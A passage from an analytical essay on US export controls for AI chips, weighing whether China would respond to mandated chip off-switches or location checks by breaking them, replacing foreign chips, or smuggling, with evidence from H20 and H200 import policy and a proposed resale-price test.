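The work on chipmaking tools looks even more like a concentrated national effort. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and it cannot export them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen, staffed partly by former ASML engineers, had built a working prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips. The project pooled state laboratories, companies and recruits from abroad to overcome a foreign restriction, much as the provocation claim predicts for chip controls. But it aimed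 to copy a machine that China could not buy, so it is evidence that China can organise such an effort, not that it would use one to defeat a chip's security.

China's domestic supply of advanced chips remains limited. Early in 2026, researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that American policy would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Those factories still depend on foreign equipment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Congress is likely to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban sales to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced it can still buy. If the ban slows Chinese production, foreign chips and any way of unlocking them will stay valuable for longer.

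### The H20 and the fear of backdoors

Beijing has already reacted to the idea of chip controls. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to locate chips and shut them down. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied the allegation and, within days, issued its public statement against backdoors and kill switches.

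ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, so China had plenty of chips to examine. A laboratory searching those chips for a hidden off-switch would need much the same skills as one trying to disable a known off-switch. Fear of backdoors could therefore lead a state to study American chips closely before any control is mandated, which would give it a head start on breaking a later one. No public evidence shows whether China did this.

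China's visible response was to buy fewer American chips. Epoch AI notes that after the United States agreed in July to reopen H20 sales, China restricted imports of the chip. China has done something similar with the more powerful H200, which the United States began to license for sale to China under a rule published in January 2026. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approves imports selectively and sometimes requires buyers to also purchase domestic chips, in a "70:30" ratio. Officials have also reportedly warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

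By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited by Crawford. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the stockpile has nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

Security fears may explain some of this caution. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list remote users in China. An American inspection would be unlikely to reassure a Chinese official who already suspected a backdoor. Tang and Tran note that such conditions can raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and encourage it to rely on its own computing power.

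Protecting domestic chipmakers is probably the larger motive. Requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips alongside the H200 would not make the H200 safe if it had a backdoor. The requirement makes more sense as a way to guarantee orders for Chinese factories, though it would also limit the damage if the United States found a way to turn the foreign chips off.

### Replacing chips or breaking their controls

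Chip controls could provoke a state into a concentrated effort to replace the chips, as Vipra expects, or to find computing power elsewhere, rather than to break the controls. China's behaviour so far fits this possibility better than the strict version of either main view. Its government has spent heavily on domestic chips and restricted foreign ones, while its companies have smuggled and rented whatever chips they could.

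Replacing foreign chips with domestic ones has a lasting advantage over breaking their controls. A break works only on chips that share a particular flaw, and the next generation may require a new break. Domestic chips are safe from every control a foreign government might impose, and making them also creates jobs and exports.

The Hong Kong stockpile suggests another reason a state might not rush to break a control. Many Chinese companies badly want computing power, but Beijing has been willing to leave hundreds of thousands of good chips unused to protect its long-term plans. A government with those priorities might not fund an effort to break a control so that companies could use more foreign chips. Without a government to pool their interests, each company might have too little at stake to fund that effort alone.

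But this argument has limits. Beijing may object to H200s because they compete with Chinese chips, yet quietly welcome smaller numbers of the most advanced chips, which have no domestic equivalent. China's armed forces also buy restricted chips, regardless of what the government tells companies to do.

A state can develop its own chips and try to defeat chip controls at the same time. An operation that RAND classes as top-priority costs up to $1 billion, about 2% of the third round of China's chip fund. Specialists are scarcer than money, but some of them could help with both tasks, since an engineer who takes apart an Nvidia chip to learn from its design may also learn how its security works.

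A break could also keep foreign chips running until domestic ones are ready. In the earlier example, unlocking the state's 450,000 chips was worth $4.5 billion. If Chinese replacements arrived halfway through the chips' useful life, that value might fall to $2.25 billion. With the same difficulty of $500 million, the state should still spend about $750 million on the search. A break would stop being worth pursuing only if replacements came quickly or Beijing placed little value on foreign chips.

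We can't tell from the record so far how much effort China would put into breaking chip controls, because the chips it has smuggled, rented and bought had no mandated off-switch or other built-in control to defeat. A secret programme to prepare for future controls would not show up in import figures or budgets. Journalists did not reveal the Shenzhen lithography project's prototype until it was months old, even though the project filled much of a factory floor and employed many people. A team studying chips in an intelligence laboratory would be far easier to hide.

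### What each view predicts

Once a mandated control is in force, the three views predict different behaviour.

| View | China's main response | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation claim | A large state team breaks the control and the government shares the result | Unrelated buyers start using the same break at about the same time |
| Price claim | Smugglers and existing state teams find workarounds | Many imperfect workarounds, and a higher cost for each smuggled chip |
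| Replacement or avoidance | Officials and companies turn to chips without the control | Limits on buying controlled chips, and more orders for domestic ones |

Prices in the Chinese resale market could help tell these apart if the control were an off-switch. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $37,500 chip might sell for about $60,000. If a similar chip with an off-switch sold for only $20,000, the $40,000 gap would show what buyers expected it to cost them to tolerate or defeat the off-switch.

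If the gap vanished within weeks, a reusable break would probably have reached the whole market. If it narrowed slowly, and by different amounts at different dealers, that would suggest separate workarounds. If it stayed wide while sales of controlled chips fell and Chinese chips sold well, buyers would be switching to Chinese chips.

This test would work badly for a location check, which is the more likely first mandate under the Chip Security Act. A chip that has reached China works whether or not it passes the check, so its buyer there has no reason to demand a discount. A failed check hurts the shell company abroad instead. Investigators would learn more from the chips' replies to the check, for instance by noticing that many chips in different countries had begun passing it in the same suspicious way.

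A break that the state kept for its own data centres would also not show up in prices. Procurement records might contain signs of one, since military buyers have named Nvidia chips in public notices. A sudden rise in contracts to analyse one model of AI chip, soon after a mandate, would be good evidence for the provocation claim. The absence of such contracts would be much weaker evidence against it, because an intelligence service would be unlikely to advertise them.
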